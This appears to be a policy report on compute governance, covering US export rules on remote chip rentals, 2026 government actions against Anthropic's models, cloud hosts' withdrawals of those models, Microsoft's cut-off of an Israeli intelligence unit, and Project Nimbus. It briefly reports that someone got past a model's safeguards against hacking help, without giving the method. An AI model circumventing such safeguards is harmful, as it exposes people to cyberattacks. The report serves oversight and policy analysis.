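A foreign data centre operator with no property in the United States may be able to ignore an American fine. But it needs American chips to grow and to replace old ones, and the US government can bar anyone from supplying them.

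Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company at $2 an hour each. The contract brings in $17.5 million a year, of which about $5 million is profit at a 30% margin. The operator also plans to buy 20,000 more chips, which would make a profit of $105 million a year at the same price and margin. If it kept the Chinese customer without a licence, it would risk losing that larger profit, which is about 20 times what it makes from the contract. It would probably comply even if it thought the rule unfair and expected never to pay a fine.

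An operator would not avoid the rule by moving to another foreign country, because the rule applies to data centres in all of them. Cisco could escape French blocking orders by withdrawing its DNS resolver from France, but an operator that moves from Malaysia to Kazakhstan still has to buy its chips from the same few companies.

Sanctions on bulletproof hosts also work through suppliers, but those hosts could find another company to connect them to the internet, as Aeza did with aurologic. Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace, and the rule should make substitutes scarcer by leaving foreign factories fewer ways to justify making advanced chips for designers in the restricted countries.

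The Bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or require licences for more of their chips. A country that hopes to become a centre for AI computing would then have its own reason to supervise local data centres.

This threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants. The Malaysian company could cancel its expansion and keep serving its Chinese customer until the H100s wore out or became too slow to rent, which might take years. It could also buy new chips through a shell company or switch to Chinese ones. China is trying to build up its own chip suppliers and has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. The more often the United States cuts off foreign companies, the more reason they have to find alternatives, and this commercial risk is behind Nvidia's argument.

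### Past rentals and doubts about enforcement

Lawyers have questioned the rule's account of what was legal before November. Morrison Foerster call its assertions about past data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access "significant but contestable". Wiley believe that export controls did not previously stop data centres from providing remote access, even to places where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

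The disagreement may depend partly on the difference between exporting chips to a company and exporting them for its use. According to the rule, earlier law already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in the restricted countries. Read broadly, that could cover chips for a data centre in Malaysia built for a single Chinese tenant, even though the tenant never owned them. But the data centre's operator could reasonably have relied on the Bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014. If the broad reading is right, an operator that applies for a licence now may draw attention to past conduct that the government could still punish. The government could remove this reason to stay silent by promising not to pursue past rentals that operators disclose.

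The Bureau will also struggle to find violations. Going by Heim and colleagues' figures, 760 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling, which is easy to overlook in a large data centre. The Bureau would need the operator's customer records to learn who was using the chips, and might have to get them from a country that did not want to help. A reseller between the operator and the final customer would make the search harder.

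Controls on physical shipments have already proved difficult to enforce. Earlier in 2026, US authorities charged several senior employees of Super Micro, a server maker, with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia AI servers into China. Inspectors might have found those servers at the border, but they have no such opportunity when a Chinese company rents chips remotely.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises doubts about whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule. Enforcement may be harder because the Bureau of Industry and Security must interpret and enforce a 132-page text that other officials wrote. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National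 Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen such a rule written outside the Bureau.

Much of the enforcement may fall to Nvidia, which can ask buyers for their customer lists and refuse to sell to companies it distrusts. Nvidia knows its buyers better than the Bureau does, but it also profits from selling to them. It will probably be strictest while Congress and the press are watching, as Cloudflare and Amazon were.

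### Parts a safety rule could reuse

The rule shows that a government can write several of the proposed AI safety duties into binding law. Some parts would transfer better than others:

| Part of the rule | Use in an AI safety rule |
|---|---|
| Tracing a customer's owners | Could identify who is behind a shell company that orders a large cluster |
| Limit measured in computing | Could exempt small customers, but would need to be much higher and count total operations if the target is frontier training |
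| Adding up linked data centres | Could make it harder to split a training run among a provider's sites |
| "Knowledge" that includes deliberate ignorance | Could stop providers from avoiding a duty by not asking questions |
| Duty that continues after the chips are delivered | Could cover a customer who changes plans halfway through a contract |
| Test based on the location of headquarters | Of little use, because it does not measure how dangerous a model is |
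| Exemption for recommender systems | Difficult to copy, because the provider has to know what the customer is computing |

The licence requirement is also stricter than the checks in the 2024 proposal, which would have let most customers continue once the provider had identified and reported them. Under the licence requirement, a provider may have to turn a customer away until the government approves the rental. The provider only has to establish who owns the customer and how many chips it is using, not whether its model is dangerous. Providers can find both facts in company registers and billing records, so their compliance would not show that they could assess models if required to.

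The US Commerce Department has already made customer checks a condition of supplying some advanced chips. In January 2026 it began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under the new rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are.

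The government could add safety conditions to such licences in the same way. An overseas data centre might get its next chips only if it agreed to report very large training runs or to shut one down when ordered. That would probably work better than fining a small foreign provider. But a data centre in Texas does not need an export licence for its chips, so Congress would still have to create an equivalent duty for data centres in the United States, where much of the most advanced training takes place. The government also used export controls directly against two Anthropic models in June 2026, but export law is built around national security and foreign policy, so it would be a poor basis for a rule about an American company whose model might cause an accident in the United States.

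## Two US government actions against Anthropic and how its cloud hosts responded

In 2026 the US government twice acted against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their clouds. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the three companies said they would keep Claude available for everything except defence work. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and about four hours later Amazon announced that it was revoking access for all users worldwide.

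### What the Pentagon's designation covered

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model cleared for classified networks. The contract ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to drop these limits.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on social media that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Wiley's *ICYMI* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the military and rent chips to Anthropic for its models. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced them to choose between their military contracts and Anthropic. The post was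 probably the closest a US official had come to telling compute providers to cut off a frontier developer.

The Pentagon's formal letters, dated 3 March, were much narrower. They relied on two laws:

- Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or commanding troops.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers a wider range of information technology. If the government issues an order under it, contractors must look for the banned supplier's products in their government work and report any they find within three business days.

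Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) explains that both designations applied only to Pentagon purchases. A contractor could still do business with Anthropic and use Claude outside its defence work. The Pentagon had never publicly applied such a designation to an American company before.

### How the cloud companies read it

Microsoft responded on 5 March, the day the Pentagon announced the designation. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google and Amazon took the same position shortly afterwards. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that the companies gave these assurances through spokespeople and did not publish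 statements.

Microsoft kept Claude in its office software, in GitHub (its service for programmers) and in its AI cloud. Google kept selling Claude through its cloud. Amazon kept Claude even in GovCloud, a part of AWS built for US government agencies and their contractors. It added a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, to GovCloud in September, as AWS (2026) announced.

This was narrow compliance and probably a correct reading of the law. In court, the Justice Department conceded that military contractors could use Claude for other work. It even said that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system. Microsoft may therefore have been more cautious than necessary in excluding the Pentagon altogether.

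The arms maker Lockheed Martin interpreted its obligations more broadly. It said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look for other AI suppliers. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier. Lockheed depends heavily on the Pentagon and bought AI models only for its own use. The cloud companies sold Claude to thousands of other customers, and heise online's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position* points out that they too stood to lose a lot of money if those customers switched to another platform.

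On 10 March, Microsoft (2026) also submitted a court brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the Section 3252 designation. It objected mainly that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but expected contractors to act immediately. Microsoft had already built Claude into products that it supplied to the military. It called the instructions "vague and ill-defined" and warned that contractors would have to redesign products and renegotiate contracts. Microsoft also sided with Anthropic on substance, arguing that AI should not conduct mass surveillance of Americans or start a war without human control.

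Microsoft asked for a pause and a negotiated settlement, and did not threaten to disobey. In April, technology trade associations filed their own brief in a separate case (TechNet, 2026).

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider ban. She ruled against the government again in August, finding that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". She also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which did not suggest that it really feared sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

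The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

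On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government. For now, the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act stands. The September ruling does not require Amazon, Google or Microsoft to stop selling Claude to civilian customers.

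### The Commerce Department's letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a public version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Fable had safeguards meant to block requests for help with hacking. Three days later, the US government told Anthropic that someone had found a way around them.

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific buyers in China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring the company to get a licence before it let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

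The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter novel because it treated a model itself as a controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. Commerce had long held that remote access is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported bypass revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said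 the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning.

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, even though the letter did not order it to cut off Americans.

Customer checks by the cloud companies would probably not have helped. Under the identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024, Amazon would have learned that a customer was, for example, an engineering company in Texas. To comply with the June letter, someone would also have had to find out which of the company's engineers were foreign nationals and keep them from using the model.

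### Four hours to a worldwide shutdown

| Date (Washington time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the letter |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | AWS announced that it was revoking access |
| 12 June, by 10 pm | Anthropic had taken both models offline |
| 12 June | Microsoft's GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant |
| 26 June | Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
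| 30 June | Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned |

AWS said in its notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models "for all users in all regions", to support compliance with the directive. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves a timestamped copy. GitHub (2026) likewise said it was acting after Anthropic's announcement. The timing at Google's cloud and Microsoft's Azure is less well documented. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* shows that the shutdown also reached a company that resells access to many developers' models. Vercel attributed its decision directly to the government's directive.

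Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments. Amazon's security staff had meanwhile helped Anthropic strengthen Fable's safeguards, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

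The June shutdown is weak evidence that a cloud company would obey a government order against a developer's wishes. The letter bound Anthropic, and the cloud companies did what their supplier asked. Amazon lists Fable 5 as a third-party product, and the charges appear on customers' bills under Anthropic's name. Amazon would have faced a much harder decision if Anthropic had refused to comply.

Amazon had its own legal reasons to act, since US export law also penalises anyone who knowingly helps another company break it. But nobody can tell from its quick response whether it would have acted without Anthropic's request. The episode shows that a cloud company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in a few hours.

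### Amazon's warning and its stake in Anthropic

Amazon may also have helped cause the June directive. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week, a source told Reuters (Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan, citing two sources familiar with Amazon, report that Amazon researchers testing Fable had found the bypass and told Anthropic. They report that Jassy mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

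Amazon has not confirmed this, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Jassy reportedly also told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models, and it is unclear whether he expected the government to restrict Anthropic's. At least five companies had raised concerns, according to an Axios report cited by GeekWire.

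If the reports are right, Amazon warned the government about a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. This is some evidence against the fear, raised by Heim and colleagues in 2024, that cloud companies will cover up for developers they partly own. But Amazon had little to gain from silence. Fable was already public, so others could have found the same bypass, and hackers using it might have attacked Amazon or its customers. Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude. A secret training run would be a better test, because a provider could keep quiet about it with much less risk of discovery.

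Google and Microsoft have financial ties to Anthropic too. Google is a long-standing investor in Anthropic and agreed in October 2025 to supply it with up to a million AI chips. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. For comparison, the Pentagon's main cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The cloud companies have other military business, but on these figures, cutting off Anthropic to protect that contract would have made little commercial sense.

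A cloud company that owns shares in an AI developer can also lose more money by obeying a shutdown order than by paying fines for disobeying it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round before the June directive. Suppose a cloud company owned 10% of a developer worth that much, and shutting down the developer's best model would reduce the developer's value by 1%. The cloud company would lose $965 million on its shares. At the AI Kill Switch Act's proposed maximum of $20 million a day, the fines would take about 48 days to reach that amount. A provider that expected to win in court within a month might prefer to keep the model running.

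Regulators could reduce this conflict of interest by setting fines high enough to outweigh the provider's stake, or by making individual executives liable. They could also require a provider to report dangers to an outside authority, so that it would not have to decide whether to risk its investment by giving a warning.

### Why the responses differed

| | Pentagon designation, March | Commerce directive, June |
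|---|---|---|
| Whom it addressed | Anthropic, with duties for military contractors | Anthropic |
| What it covered | Anthropic's products in certain defence work | Two named models |
| How clear it was | Hegseth's post and the formal letters conflicted | Clear about the models, but hard to apply to foreign users alone |
| Main threat | Loss of military business | Civil and criminal penalties |
| What the developer wanted | To keep its customers and overturn the designation | To withdraw the models while seeking their return |
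| What the cloud companies did | Kept Claude outside defence work | Withdrew the two models at Anthropic's request |

Anthropic's position probably explains much of the difference. The cloud companies supported their supplier both times, by reading the designation narrowly in March and by shutting down two models in June. Both responses also protected their revenue. Removing Claude from all their customers in March would have ended an established business, whereas Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was shut down. Customers could keep using older Claude models, and AWS told them in its notice that they could do so "in full confidence".

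The orders also left different amounts of room for interpretation. The cloud companies already knew which customers were military, so they could separate defence contracts from other work. Separating foreign users from Americans was much harder, so Anthropic withdrew the models from more people than the letter required.

The government threatened stronger penalties in June, but it directed the threat at Anthropic. Commerce warned that disobedience could lead to civil and criminal penalties, while a contractor that ignored the Pentagon's designation mainly risked losing its military contracts. The threat may therefore have affected the cloud companies mostly through Anthropic, which had less than a day to choose between risking prosecution and losing a few weeks of sales.

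### A future order to withdraw a hosted model

A government could probably get cloud companies to withdraw a dangerous model quickly if the developer agreed. It could send the order to the developer, as Commerce did, and the developer could pass it on to its hosts and resellers. The cloud companies would not have to judge the model or search their customers' files.

If the developer resisted, the government would need to send an order directly to the host. The order should name the model and its versions, say whether it applies in one country or everywhere, and set a deadline. A broad statement like Hegseth's would encourage the host's lawyers to look for the narrowest reasonable interpretation. Even if the order were clear, a host with a large stake in the developer might ask a court to suspend it, as Microsoft did in March. The host would probably obey in the meantime if disobedience were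 a crime, though neither episode tested this.

Mistakes do more harm when access is cut off quickly. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said that British hospitals and researchers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. It took Anthropic 19 days to get the model back. Several European politicians responded by calling for AI that foreign governments could not switch off. If European customers move to local hosts, a future American order will reach fewer of them. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

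Developers can also give cloud companies safety duties by contract. GitHub offered Fable 5 on the condition that Anthropic could keep users' requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. AWS says that Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 comes with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever it is sold. Cloud companies seem willing to accept such rules to get a popular model, though they might fight the same rules from a regulator. But a developer that wants fewer safety checks can leave such rules out of its contracts.

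### Customers with their own copy

None of this would work as well for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. A cloud company can remove the hosted version from its catalogue, but customers can still run their own copies.

Suppose the government ordered AWS to withdraw an open-weight model from DeepSeek. AWS already lets a company's administrators block DeepSeek's models by name in Bedrock, its hosted AI service (AWS), so it could easily remove them from the catalogue. But if a hospital had copied the same weights to a machine it rents from AWS, they would look to AWS like any other file on a customer's disk, perhaps under a different name. AWS could search disks for exact copies, but that would break its promise not to inspect customers' data unless the law required it. The search would also miss any copy the hospital had trained further, because even slight training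 changes the file.

AWS could ask its customers whether they were running the model and close the accounts of those that admitted it. Honest customers would stop running it, but AWS wouldn't be able to identify dishonest ones this way because they would say nothing. Closing a suspected customer's whole account might also shut down unrelated services, such as a hospital's patient records.

The developer could not help much either, because a company like DeepSeek does not know everyone who has downloaded its models and cannot make them delete their copies. Anthropic could ask its hosts to revoke Fable 5 because it controlled who had the weights. US export controls would also be weak, since they generally do not cover technology or software that anyone can freely obtain. A government could ban the use of such a model by statute, but cloud companies could reliably enforce the ban only on the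 copies they run themselves.

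## Microsoft, Google and Amazon when the customer is a government

Governments can be harder to police than private cloud customers. They can negotiate their own contract terms, and their secrecy laws may stop a provider's local staff from telling head office what they know. Even so, in September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Google and Amazon had reportedly signed a contract with Israel that barred them from cutting off services in this way. Earlier in 2025, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account after the US government sanctioned him.

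### What Unit 8200 stored with Microsoft

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israel, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

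Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record almost everyone's calls, and he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate, specially protected area within Azure. By July 2025, the Israeli military was keeping about 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, enough for some 200 million hours of recorded calls. The reporters could not tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other army units also used Azure.

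Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The army said it followed international law and later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

People involved disagree about how much Microsoft knew. The unit had told the company it meant to move up to 70% of its data, including top secret material, to Azure. One intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and could easily have guessed the rest. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known about the surveillance of civilians.

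### One review that found nothing and one that did

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli military business once. Some of its employees had been protesting for months as No Azure for Apartheid, and in May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. That month, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

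Microsoft cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, but the recordings its review missed were on Microsoft's own machines. The review probably missed them because it relied on employees who did not tell head office everything. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from a research group on business and human rights, concludes that "those who knew most told the least". Some of the employees who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

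After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review because the new allegations were more precise. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. No court or regulator had ordered this. Microsoft enforced its standard terms against an important customer under their ban on mass surveillance of civilians, but only after seven weeks of publicity. In that respect it behaved much as Cloudflare and Amazon had with private customers.

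The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft kept supplying the defence ministry with software, ordinary cloud storage and computing, AI services such as translation, and help with cybersecurity. The unit also had time to prepare, and quickly moved its recordings out of the Netherlands after the August article, reportedly to AWS, according to The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*.

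Israel may not have moved all its data before Microsoft cut off access. In a US court case against a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, prosecutors want to use six recordings of phone calls. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) reports that an Israeli official told the FBI that Israel had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. The defendant asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies. If the official is right, the cut-off had some effect, part of which was to make evidence for a criminal trial harder to check.

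### Detecting misuse from business records

Microsoft says neither its staff nor its lawyers read any of the ministry's data. They reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was buying AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy promises.

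A provider that investigated AI misuse this way would learn little more from its billing records than how many chips an intelligence agency had rented. It would have little reason to start investigating without a tip from someone who knew what the chips were for.

A provider may learn more about how a customer uses its services from emails and messages than from bills. A customer with unusual needs has to explain some of them to the provider's engineers, and Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200. A provider could have someone outside the customer's country review such requests. But engineers who work with an intelligence agency usually need a security clearance from its government, and the law may forbid them to share what they learn, even with their employer.

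Microsoft seems to have recognised this problem. In June 2026 its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announced that its inquiry had ended. The company promised to examine how it manages foreign security clearances, check national security contracts more carefully before signing, and review how it applies its policies when circumstances change. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. The inquiry had considered whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli military, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026).

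Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli business, left at the end of May 2026. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises his record and does not mention the inquiry. But Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that he left after investigators examined a claim that his team had not been open with head office about the ministry's use of Azure. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli subsidiary under its French one.

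Globes also reports that Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Protest organisers still want Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

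### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion Israeli government contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to ministries and the military for an initial seven years. Israeli officials worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might pressure the companies to cut Israel off. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a joint investigation based on leaked finance ministry documents, describes what the officials demanded in return for the contract.

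Under the reported terms, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their acceptable-use policies. If they do, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may put any data on their machines and use any service, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept such terms.

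| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Google and Amazon under Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rules apply | Microsoft's standard terms | The Nimbus contract, ahead of the companies' own terms |
| Can the provider suspend service for misuse? | Yes, and it did | No, or it pays penalties |
| Main location of the data | The Netherlands | Data centres built in Israel |

AWS was able to suspend Parler immediately because its contract allowed it to. It apparently gave up that power in its 2021 contract with Israel.

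The money alone hardly explains why the companies accepted this. Even if AWS had received the whole $1.2 billion, that would have been about $170 million a year, less than 0.2% of its 2024 revenue. The companies may have hoped to win more business from other governments, or thought a dispute was unlikely.

A further clause, which the reporters call the "winking mechanism", covers secret demands for data. If a US court orders Google to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, Google must pay the Israeli government within 24 hours of handing over the data. The payment is a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the telephone code of the country demanding the data followed by zeros. Google would pay 1,000 shekels for an American demand, because the US code is 1, and 3,900 for an Italian one, because Italy's is 39. If even this would break the court's order, the company pays 100,000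 shekels, from which Israel learns that some country has obtained its data but not which one.

Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that such a signal might violate a secrecy order. Israeli officials noted that a company might have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law. Neither company answered questions about whether it had ever sent the signal.

Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google denied involvement in anything illegal and said its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern Nimbus, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's finance ministry denied that Israel makes companies break the law, but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests. All three left the main report about suspending service largely unchallenged.

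In November 2026 the Guardian published more documents, this time about Amazon. They show that the Israeli army moved 3.5 million photographs to AWS to track Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) reports that the army had told Amazon about this use. If so, Amazon can't rely on its earlier statement that it cannot see what its customers run. There is no public sign that Amazon has cut off any service.

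Staff pressure has not had much visible effect at Google either. *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026) reports that a group of employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, resigned in October 2026 over sales of AI for military use. They said Google did not adequately supervise the use of its systems. Google has meanwhile deepened its military ties.

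### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was sanctioned first, and American companies could no longer provide him with services without a licence or an exemption.

The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Smith said in June that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. That denial covered the court as a whole, and Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access. It also said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

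It remains unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court's administrators did so after talking to the company. The difference may not matter much, because if Microsoft had warned the court that keeping Khan's account open would put the whole service at risk, the court would have had little choice but to close it.

Microsoft later became either less cautious or more confident about the law. When the United States imposed sanctions on four of the court's judges in June 2025, the company told the New York Times that it had not suspended their email. It said it had changed its policies to protect customers in such disputes. By the end of 2025, 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors were under US sanctions.

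The court did not rely on the new policy. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

A provider's home government has the most power over it because it can punish the company's executives as well as the company. The ICC sanctions and the Commerce Department's plan for customer checks rest on the same emergency-powers law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. If the ICC paid Microsoft $50 a month for each of 1,000 users, the revenue would be $600,000 a year, less than the maximum criminal fine of $1 million for a single violation. Microsoft also earns about half its revenue in the United States, so it could not escape the law by leaving the country, as Cisco did to escape a French court order.

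Other governments have less power over the company, and that power depends largely on what the company keeps within their borders. European law mattered to Microsoft in the Unit 8200 case because the recordings were in the Netherlands, and Globes reports that the company feared legal trouble there. After the unit moved its data elsewhere, Dutch regulators had much less basis to act.

### The move to domestic clouds

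Europeans concluded from the ICC dispute that an American president might be able to turn off services their governments depend on. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein was already replacing Microsoft's software with open-source programs, and more European public bodies have since considered doing the same. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave them another reason to switch.

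American providers have tried to reassure European governments. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, run by EU residents. But Microsoft could lose in court, and Amazon still owns its European cloud, so a US order to the parent company might apply to it. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent.

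For its domestic cloud, Israel kept the American companies but had them build data centres on Israeli soil, and it used the Nimbus contract to limit what they could do. This gives it modern technology without much risk that a company will act on its own, though the US government could still order Google or Amazon to stop service. A government that runs openDesk on its own servers avoids that risk as well, but has to maintain the system itself.

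Email is much easier to replace than AI computing. The United States can restrict a country's supply of advanced chips even when no American company runs its data centres, though a government that already has the chips can keep using them.

### AI safety duties for states

After the Unit 8200 decision, Lawfare argued that private companies as well as governments can now use "kill switches" against state surveillance. Whether a company could use one against a state's dangerous AI project depends on who owns the machines and where the machines are.

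| Who is using the chips | Who could stop the work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A US agency, on an American cloud | Another part of the US government | Secrecy, and the provider's government contracts |
| A foreign government, on an American cloud | The provider or the US government | Contract terms like those of Nimbus, and machines on foreign soil |
| Any government, in its own data centre | Only that government, though others could restrict new chips | No provider to carry out an order |

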